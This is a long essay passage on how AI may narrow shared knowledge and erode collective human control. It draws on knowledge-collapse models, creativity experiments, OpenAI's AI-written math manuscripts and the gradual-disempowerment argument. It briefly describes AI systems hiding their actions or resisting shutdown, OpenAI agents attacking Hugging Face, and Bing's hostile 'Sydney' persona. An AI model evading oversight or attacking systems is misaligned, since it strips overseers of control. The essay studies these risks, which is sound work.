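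Now suppose they all follow one adviser that is right 90% of the time. Each person's chance of being right rises from 60% to 90%, but the group's falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone is wrong whenever the adviser is. Following the adviser is still reasonable for each person, since anyone who went back to her own judgement would be wrong four times as often.

The harm depends on how many people copy the adviser while the rest judge for themselves:

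| People who copy the adviser | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 or more | 90% |

The group does better when a few voters copy the adviser, because the adviser is more accurate than any one voter. But once 20 people copy it, the group has lost more than half its advantage over the adviser.

The example overstates how well most real groups would do, because people read the same newspapers and repeat the same rumours. If a rumour misled everybody on one question in ten, the majority could be right at most 90% of the time, and the adviser would do no harm. If voters were independent but each was right only 55% of the time, the majority would be right about 84% of the time, and the adviser would improve the group. An adviser that was right 99% of the time would do slightly better than the 101 original voters, but worse than 1,001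 independent voters, whose majority would almost never be wrong.

Many decisions don't involve a vote. If 101 managers each choose a supplier for their own company, following the adviser raises the average number of good choices from 61 to 91. But one time in ten they all choose badly, so none can learn from a competitor who chose well.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a formal model of systems that pool people's beliefs. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system makes people worse at learning about at least one aspect of the world.

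### Cheap access to common ideas

A machine can also narrow what people know even when its answers are correct. The Decoder gives the example of someone who asks a language model what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". If everyone gets the same answer, fewer people will hear about the other causes.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates what happens when such answers take little effort to get. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people choose whether to take a sample from the whole curve, take one from AI, or do nothing. Sampling the whole curve takes the most effort, like spending a day in an archive. The AI sample takes less effort but always comes from the middle. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge.

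People profit when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth. Rare ideas therefore gain value when everyone neglects them, and people gradually learn this from earlier rounds. But every ten rounds a new generation takes over and assumes that what the public currently knows is all there is to know.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where they are identical, to 1, where they don't overlap. The distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. The last figure is more than four times the first, though he describes it as 3.2 times.

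Knowledge narrowed much less when people learned quickly which samples were valuable, or when the AI left out only the rarest ideas. Without new generations, public knowledge lost its rarest ideas but didn't keep narrowing. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and the simulation can't show how much real chatbots leave out. The simulated AI also has a fixed limit, whereas a chatbot user can ask for a minority view if she suspects there is one.

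### Why solving one's own problem helps others

People also add to shared knowledge without meaning to. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system, but she learns something about the software that could help others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI supplies the fix.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. An investor needs to know how shares and bonds work, and also how soon she will need her money. The outcome depends mainly on four variables:

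- Effort is how hard people work at learning. It teaches them about their own case and also produces a little general knowledge.
- The shared stock is the general knowledge available to everyone. It goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI accuracy is how good the machine's advice is about the particular case.
- Aggregation is how widely people pool what they learn.

Each person weighs her effort against what she gains from it and ignores what others gain. When AI advice gets better, her effort improves her decision less, so she puts in less. If everyone does the same, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. People then understand less of what their knowledge of particular cases means, so that knowledge is less useful, and the reward for effort falls again.

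Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge, X, by how precisely people know the general facts. If people's effort adds A to the stock and the world changes by an amount D, the next period's stock X′ follows from 1/X′ = 1/(X + A) + D. Suppose X and A are both 1 and D is 0.5. Then X′ is also 1, because people add just enough to keep up with the change. If AI halves what they add, the stock falls to 0.86 in the next period. If effort fell no further, the stock would eventually settle at 0.78, but a smaller stock discourages effort, so the stock falls below that level.

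The stock of knowledge can fall to zero only if people respond strongly enough to the reward for effort. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, the stock settles at a lower level above zero. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, the stock falls to zero once it is below a critical level. More accurate AI raises that level, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock falls to zero wherever it starts. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

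The number four comes from how effort and reward shrink when little shared knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain the stock shrinks with the square of the stock's size, while the reward for effort shrinks with the square root. If the stock falls to a hundredth of its size, maintaining it takes a ten-thousandth of the effort, but the reward falls to a tenth. If people's effort falls four times as fast as the reward in percentage terms, it also drops to a ten-thousandth (0.1⁴), which is just enough to maintain the stock. If it falls any faster, people can't maintain even the little knowledge they have left.

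As AI becomes more accurate, people in the model are at first better off and later worse off. Each improvement in already good advice adds less, while the loss of shared knowledge does more damage. Better pooling of what people learn always helps, but only a little. To withstand AI that is twice as precise, a very large community would need roughly the square of its original number of people, so a thousand would have to become a million.

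### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured how strongly people's effort to learn responds to its reward. A collapse would require a large response, with a 10% fall in the reward reducing effort by about a third. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) expect this response to vary considerably between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, while someone who learns a program only to finish a task may happily stop learning it. Even when effort responds less strongly, better AI still reduces shared knowledge in the model.

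The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge, which is often untrue. A patient can benefit from the right tablets without knowing any medicine, and an investor who knows no finance can benefit from an AI system that combines general knowledge with knowledge of the investor's case. The system still has to get its general knowledge from somewhere, so the assumption is more reasonable for society than for each person who asks for advice.

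In the basic model, only people produce shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a version in which AI produces some. In that version, shared knowledge never falls to zero, but it still declines as AI advice improves, unless AI's contribution can fully replace people's. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI can help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's fix into clear instructions, so people could produce more shared knowledge with less effort.

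Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the people in the model are all alike and its generations never overlap. Robbins thinks including varied people and overlapping generations would change the model's main conclusions about stability. In a real workplace, people who learned before AI can teach those who arrive later, though that only delays the problem if nobody replaces them.

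The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

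These declines fit the model, but fewer questions don't necessarily mean less new knowledge. Some of the missing questions probably had good answers already. Programmers may also be solving new problems in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count them. A better test would be whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people stop contributing, as the model predicts, but nobody has yet observed the whole cycle.

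### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

Experiments can test whether AI narrows the range of ideas people produce. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), reports an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another.

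Later results are mostly similar. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced a narrower range of ideas. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had people in India and the United States write about their own culture, and AI suggestions moved the Indian participants towards American writing styles. In their essay study, Kosmyna and colleagues also found that essays written with ChatGPT were more alike.

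Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with over 800 people, published in 2025. Participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. Seeing many AI examples did not make people's ideas more creative, but it made them more varied as a group. The participants saw only a handful of examples and still had to think of their own ideas. People who can ask a chatbot for a finished idea may be more likely to end up with the same one as each other.

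*Doom Researching* (2026) similarly interprets this research as evidence that the overall range of ideas shrinks when many people use similar systems, although individuals still have unusual ones. The experiments are short and usually involve a single AI model. People who use different systems over several years might influence one another in ways that a one-hour session can't capture.

There is less direct evidence about opinions. AI search summaries and AI debaters can shift people's views, but the experiments on them did not test whether a population's views become more alike.

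Similar answers are sometimes desirable. If a hundred nurses ask for the safe dose of a drug, they should all get the same number. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that sameness becomes a problem when a few models control much of people's access to knowledge, because the companies behind them then influence what the public talks about. The title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes the case for having a variety of models. Variety helps only if the models make different mistakes.

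Text that people write themselves can also become more alike. In an example from *RAG Collapse* (2026), a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes her own article about them. Software that detects AI writing would not flag her article, but the article passes on the chatbot's list to readers and perhaps to future AI models. Journalists who all read Google's top results had much the same problem, though AI makes such articles far cheaper to produce.

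### Hundreds of proofs at once

AI can also give society results that few or no people understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject better than they do. These scientists may also believe they are considering every promising hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test, or treat a tool as neutral when its data and design reflect particular choices. As a result, science could produce more while people understand less. Messeri and Crockett argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it does.

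On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a month to check and understand each manuscript, the collection would take 60 years of work.

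The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. That left 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. Independent experts therefore have yet to confirm most of the collection.

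Some of the manuscripts are hard to read even for experts. Melissa Lee wrote in The Conversation that a senior colleague looked up a problem that had long interested him and found the text so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal reviewer. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which summarises her account, adds that Lee asked another OpenAI model about one of the most prominent results and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination. Either model could be wrong, and someone who can't follow the proof has no good way to tell which.

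### Knowing that and knowing why

A Lean proof is very good evidence that a result is true, and probably better than the approval of a tired reviewer. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means, and judge whether the result is new or important. Even a correct proof may leave them with little idea why the result holds.

Odd numbers show the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. The sum of the first four, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, is 16, or 4², and the sum of the first five is 25, or 5². A computer can certify that this pattern always holds. But someone who draws 16 dots in a square, then adds nine more along two sides and the corner between them, can see why it holds. Each odd number is the number of dots needed to complete the next square. This gives her a way to start looking for a similar pattern in cubes, which the certificate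 alone does not.

A society can do a lot with results it doesn't understand, but it can do more with explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. His explanation, that aspirin stops the body from making certain hormone-like substances, helped researchers develop other painkillers and understand why small doses make blood clots less likely. Without explanations, people have to ask the machine about each new case, and may not notice when a result no longer applies. They may also have to rely on the machine to choose the next questions. A whole society could fail the understanding condition for control in this way.

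Mathematicians have accepted proofs of this kind before. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person reasonably could. Many mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying, but one opaque proof did little harm to the subject, while hundreds at once could do more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that working through hard problems produces new techniques and questions. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this same by-product of effort disappears when AI supplies the answer.

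People can also come to understand a result after a machine has produced it. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the disproof has already inspired further mathematics. The company plans to fund workshops on understanding AI-produced results. Such results will be easier to understand if the machine shows where its ideas came from. But experts told Scientific American that two of the results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

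### How AI can widen what people know

People have long feared that new technology will damage knowledge. Peterson mentions the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te, who argued in the twelfth century that books were making scholars careless and spreading errors. Printed books surely spread the same errors to many readers, but they also let far more people learn, compare texts and notice mistakes.

AI has already added a great deal to shared knowledge. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, and that more than three million researchers use its predictions. Biologists can learn from these structures what a protein probably looks like, but not why it folds that way. The structures are still general knowledge, so it is hard to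 believe that AI only uses up what people produce. The argument that AI adds to knowledge is weaker in fields such as history or management, where nobody can quickly check a machine's answer against an experiment or a proof.

AI can also correct people's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The same ability to persuade could spread false beliefs, so the benefit depends on who writes the instructions.

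People can keep much of the benefit of copying if they sometimes check what they copy. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, but when too many people copy, the copied knowledge goes out of date, and the group ends up no better off than if everyone had learned alone, a result known as Rogers' paradox. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI system that had learned from the population. The paradox persisted until people could relearn something for themselves whenever the copied answer failed. To do this, they must be able to tell that it failed and still know how to learn without the machine.

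In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Bloom learned of these solutions through GPT-5, but he still knew enough to correct the company's claim about what it had done.

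## Whether a whole society can stay in charge

The five conditions for actual control also apply to a society. Suppose a country hands its tax office over to AI systems. For its people to keep control of how it collects taxes, electing a government with a different plan would have to change the system, someone they can question would have to understand how the system works, and officials would have to notice errors in time to correct them. People's wishes about tax would also have to be their own, and the country would need enough trained staff, or another supplier, to take over the work.

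No single citizen has to meet all these conditions, but the country needs some way for people to reach a common decision and carry it out. It could lack this even if every citizen had full control of their own AI assistant.

### Everyone in control and no one in control

Suppose a city has 100 accounting firms, and each trains one beginner a year. A firm that gives the beginner's work to AI saves $10,000 a year. But each firm that switches leaves the city with fewer experienced accountants to hire later, which costs every firm, including the one that switched, $200 a year. A firm therefore gains $9,800 a year by switching, whatever the others do. If all 100 switch, each firm loses $20,000 a year to save $10,000.

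Every manager got the staffing she chose and could reverse her choice at any time. Yet every firm is $10,000 a year worse off, and a firm that went back to training beginners by itself would lose another $9,800. The firms could solve the problem by agreeing to train one beginner each, but only if they could enforce the agreement.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. They also point out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. The firms control their own staffing but not the city's supply of accountants, and they didn't lose control of that supply to anyone.

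A loss of control at a low level doesn't always matter at a higher one. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Titanic, which would have stayed afloat, and probably reached New York, if the iceberg had ruptured only four of its watertight compartments instead of five. Shipbuilders can calculate how many flooded compartments a ship will survive, but nobody can calculate how many tasks a society can hand over to machines and still stay in charge.

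### Losing control without anyone taking it

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine people's control, for example by hiding what they do or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions and stop overseeing them. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to check, or people may trust the system and not be required to check it. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

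Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide which buildings its fire inspectors visit. In the first year, two officials check the list every week and find little to correct. One retires and the city doesn't replace her. The other moves to a busier department. The system has done nothing to escape supervision. The mayor could order new checks, but she doesn't know that the old ones have stopped.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also attributes passive loss of control to competition and strong trust in AI systems. It describes a scheme that grades losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. The three grades are little harm and easy to interrupt, great harm and easy to interrupt, and great harm and hard to interrupt. The scheme has no grade for a loss that does little harm but is hard to interrupt,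 which is how a passive loss would probably begin. For example, if the city's system works well for 15 years, nobody dies in a fire because of it, but the last person who could draw up the list by hand may have retired.

The *International AI Safety Report* counts something as a loss of control only if people have no clear way to regain it. The city could still regain control by hiring inspectors from elsewhere and training new ones. This would be much harder if every other city were in the same position. The report says that passive loss of control has received "particularly limited study".

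### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces the people these depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could become permanent, and could even end in human extinction, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes, attention and consent.
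2. AI can replace much of what people supply.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that make the replacement.
4. Once institutions need people less, votes and purchases won't be enough to keep them serving human interests.
5. Changes in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. It concerns what happens to people's collective influence, unlike Sharma and colleagues' situational disempowerment, which concerns what a conversation does to one person.

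### Why institutions serve people

A person in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn money, and she can pay them because she also does useful work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Because people produce and buy most things, the economy mostly makes what people want.

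States depend on people too. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow his orders. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroyed all its believers would have had nobody left to spread it.

One objection is that institutions often look after people they don't need. Most rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. That reply is probably right, but it means pensions depend partly on votes and sympathy, and AI doesn't remove either.

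The opposite and more troubling objection is that being useful to an institution doesn't ensure decent treatment. Plantation owners needed the labour of enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have often done terrible things to people they relied on. They claim only that people who supply something necessary keep some power, because they can strike, flee, rebel or work badly, and this is hard to dispute.

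### How fast AI could replace people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it may eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs people might otherwise move into. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI systems increasingly work that out too.

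Wages may give a government little warning, because they could rise for years before collapsing. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, however fast the technology improves. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

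If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies have much more time to respond, but this doesn't refute an argument about gradual change. The accounting firms would end up in the same position if they switched over 30 years instead of three. Slow change gives people time to agree on rules, but it also makes it easy to put off agreeing. Their other prediction, that people will work at controlling AI, is a stronger reply, because institutions would still need that work. But the reply holds only if those people really control the AI, and many people who approve machines' proposals today don't have real control.

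### Whether competition leaves a choice

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to companies that don't. An AI system can work all night, and a company can copy it for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies and workers may also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which makes that more likely. States face similar pressure, because one that refuses to automate its army or economy may fall behind a rival that automates.

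The software company that He and colleagues studied is an example of how this might begin. It let more code through without human review, and the researchers found no obvious damage.

Competition doesn't always push people out, because laws can bind all the competitors at once. An airline could save money by flying large airliners with one pilot, but regulators require at least two, so no airline loses business to a rival that flies with one. The same kind of rule would protect the accounting firms from this pressure.

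Kulveit and colleagues agree that such rules can help, but expect them to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it or lobbying against it. A second pilot adds fairly little to the cost of a flight, but if a human reviewer made a service ten times as expensive, companies would be under far more pressure to drop the reviewer. Countries would also need to agree on the rules, or the most powerful economies might be those that had kept the fewest people in charge. Aviation shows that international rules are possible, though it is much easier for a country to turn away a foreign plane than to keep out a foreign AI service.

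### States that live on oil

The closest existing parallel to a state that doesn't need its people is a rentier state, which gets much of its money from a resource such as oil. Its government can pay for an army and buy the loyalty of powerful families without taxing most citizens. People who pay little tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and the government has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think the same could happen in states funded by taxes on AI companies.

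Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from its citizens' work and spending. If it neglects the schools and citizens' output eventually falls by a tenth, it loses $8 billion. If AI companies instead supply $90 billion and citizens only $10 billion, the same neglect costs it $1 billion. Its financial incentive to keep the schools good has fallen by seven eighths, even if it cares about its citizens as much as before.

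Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive a change in who pays for them.

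But Norway still needs its people. Most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and Norwegians staff the ministries, courts and police. Even the most oil-dependent monarchy needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces. AI could replace officials and some soldiers as well as the taxes people pay, so the history of oil states can't show what would happen if it did. The comparison supports the claim that a state's source of income matters, but not the prediction that democracy will fail.

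### What votes can do

Democracies already govern much work that voters don't understand. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they notice when prices rise, and they can vote out the government that appointed the bank's leaders. Voters might control a government run largely by AI in the same way, by judging its results.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every citizen must understand the machinery. But voters get a lot of help. Central bankers publish their reasons, economists at universities and newspapers criticise them, and staff can resign in protest. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI may write laws, interpret them and check the results. If one company's AI system set interest rates and a closely related system wrote economic commentary, voters would still notice rising prices, but might not learn that the bank had caused them.

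People inside a government can also refuse to obey it. In October 1989, security forces in the East German city of Leipzig did not fire on about 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. An automated force would hold its fire only if its builders had designed it to. They could design it to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened young soldiers would, but the government would probably choose the design.

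### Owning the machines

If AI takes over most paid work, people could still live on income from shares in AI companies or on payments from the state. This is the most practical objection to the claim that people will lose their economic power. This income would prevent a lot of hardship. It would also keep people buying things, so companies would still have a reason to make what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem to the state. A government depends on workers for taxes, but if people live on its payments instead, they depend on the government. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved it. The money was theirs only as long as the state chose to pay it, much as a slave with a kindly master is free only as long as the master allows it. Most Alaskans still had jobs, though,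 and they could vote against politicians who cut the dividend.

Private shares are harder for a government to take away, but they may not bring much influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to factory owners. The landowners stayed comfortable, but the people who overtook them were also human, so the comparison offers only partial reassurance to AI's critics or its defenders.

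People could even get richer while losing influence. Suppose they direct 90% of an economy and AI systems direct 10%. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%:

| Years from the start | Growth of the part people direct | Share of the economy people direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% |
| 10 | 34% | 47% |
| 20 | 81% | 8% |

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get food or energy. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art and reach more people than before but have little say in the states around them. Some people may find 8% of a vast economy acceptable, but they would risk having little power to object if the rest of the economy needed their land or electricity.

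AI could also represent people instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. A delegate that did only what its own client wanted wouldn't change the outcome for the accounting firms, since each firm wanted to switch. But delegates might also address the lack of coordination by negotiating an agreement among all 100 firms in an afternoon and monitoring whether everyone kept it. This would work only if the delegates were loyal to their clients and didn't shape their clients' wishes, and if expensive delegates couldn't outwit cheap ones.

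### Whether the changes reinforce one another

Institutions can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread a problem. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public opinion. In their scenario, AI companies grow richer by replacing workers, then use the money to win favourable laws and persuade people that the change is good, which makes the companies richer still.

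People could also gradually lose influence over culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the articles became training material for later AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues report that unrelated models, including one from Meta, would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, not only because people liked it.

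Jedlička (2026) gives the most thorough criticism of this part of the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that in gradual scenarios every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have reacted to new technology by organising, striking, voting and fighting over it. Their reactions also depend on what they believe is coming. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička similarly expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

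Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and answered that AI companies would use their growing power to weaken the resistance. But Jedlička is right that they say little about how such a conflict would go, and their own example, tobacco, counts partly against them. In the United States, doctors, courts and campaigners eventually beat a very rich industry and cut the share of adults who smoke from over 40% in 1965 to under 12% now, though this took decades and millions of people died in the meantime.

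The doctors could fight the tobacco companies because their income and knowledge came from elsewhere. Opponents of an AI company may depend on its products for their research, publicity and perhaps income. Resistance can also backfire. Jedlička's own history of weapons includes the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to put far more money into military science. He shows that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, but he doesn't show that the good ones are likely.

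### From delegation to permanent loss

Someone who thought each of the five steps was 80% likely and independent of the others would give the whole argument a probability of 33% (0.8⁵). The steps are probably not independent. If AI does replace most human work, competition has probably been strong, so the combined probability should be higher than 33%. But the calculation shows why a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

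The conclusion also requires the loss of influence to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. On this view, a country whose tax office runs entirely on AI is much better placed to regain influence if it still trains tax officials.

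Nobody has yet observed a society going through all these steps. The evidence consists of historical comparisons, economic models and small early signs, such as code that nobody reads and approvals given without checking. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complicated laws become. Such measures could show whether people are losing influence, but it would be harder to tell whether they could still regain it, because a society may find that out only by trying.

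### Who could stop what in 2026

Attempts to slow AI down in 2026 were a small test of whether a society can stay in charge. Some companies showed that they could stop their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

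None of these companies could make its competitors stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one measure it could take alone. One would expect this of a company in the accounting firms' position, though companies also have obvious reasons to prefer promises that don't slow their sales.

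The United States government has far more power to bind all the companies at once, but President Trump refused to use it to slow them down. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

This doesn't show that Americans have lost control of AI. A government that doesn't want to slow the industry can still have the power to do so, and voters can elect a different one. Testing whether the outcome responds to people's wishes would require a case in which most voters clearly wanted a slowdown and made it a priority. The pauses do show that, in 2026, the people who could stop a training run within days were the ones who ran it. They could keep it stopped for weeks without much help, but probably not for years while their rivals carried on.

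### What experts expected in 2022

Many experts already doubted that people would keep control before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) describes a canvass that Pew Research Center and Elon University carried out in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release. They asked 540 technology developers, business leaders, researchers and activists whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of those who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

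These figures are weak evidence of what experts in general believed. Pew Research Center invited people from its own database and counted whoever replied, and it calls the canvass nonscientific. The margin of error for a random sample of 540 people, about four percentage points, therefore doesn't apply. Pew also describes those who said yes as people who "hope or expect" this outcome, so some of them may have been hoping for it rather than predicting it.

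The written answers are more useful than the percentages. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, predicted that companies would compete to offer people personal AI systems that fitted their values, while AI made public policy without human control. His prediction separates individual control from collective control. Robert Atkinson, who led a technology policy institute, was much less worried, partly because he thought nobody would use a system that didn't improve people's lives. But each of the accounting firms bought a system that improved its own position, and they all ended up worse off.

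J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected people to ask "which humans are in control" and whether anyone would hold them responsible for failures. The pauses of 2026 support him so far, since only a few company leaders could stop the most advanced systems, which had hundreds of millions of users.

The canvass also asked only whether designers would offer people control. Barrett Caldwell, an engineering professor at Purdue University, told Pew Research Center that they would, but that most people wouldn't use it unless it was easy and cheap. He compared such control to privacy settings, which people can change but mostly leave as they are. Someone who agreed with him could have answered yes and still expected most people to have very little control in practice.

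## Ways to keep control and the feeling of it

A control that nobody uses, or that does nothing, leaves people no more in charge than before. So for any proposal to keep people in control, we need to ask which of the five conditions it restores and whether it makes people feel more or less in charge. A bigger "approve" button might make the payments clerk feel more in charge, but it wouldn't help her catch more bad payments.

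### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question before they can accept a machine's answer. In the simplest version, a person answers first, then sees the machine's answer and decides whether to change hers. This could help with the intervention condition, because she can compare the two answers.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. In some rounds, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

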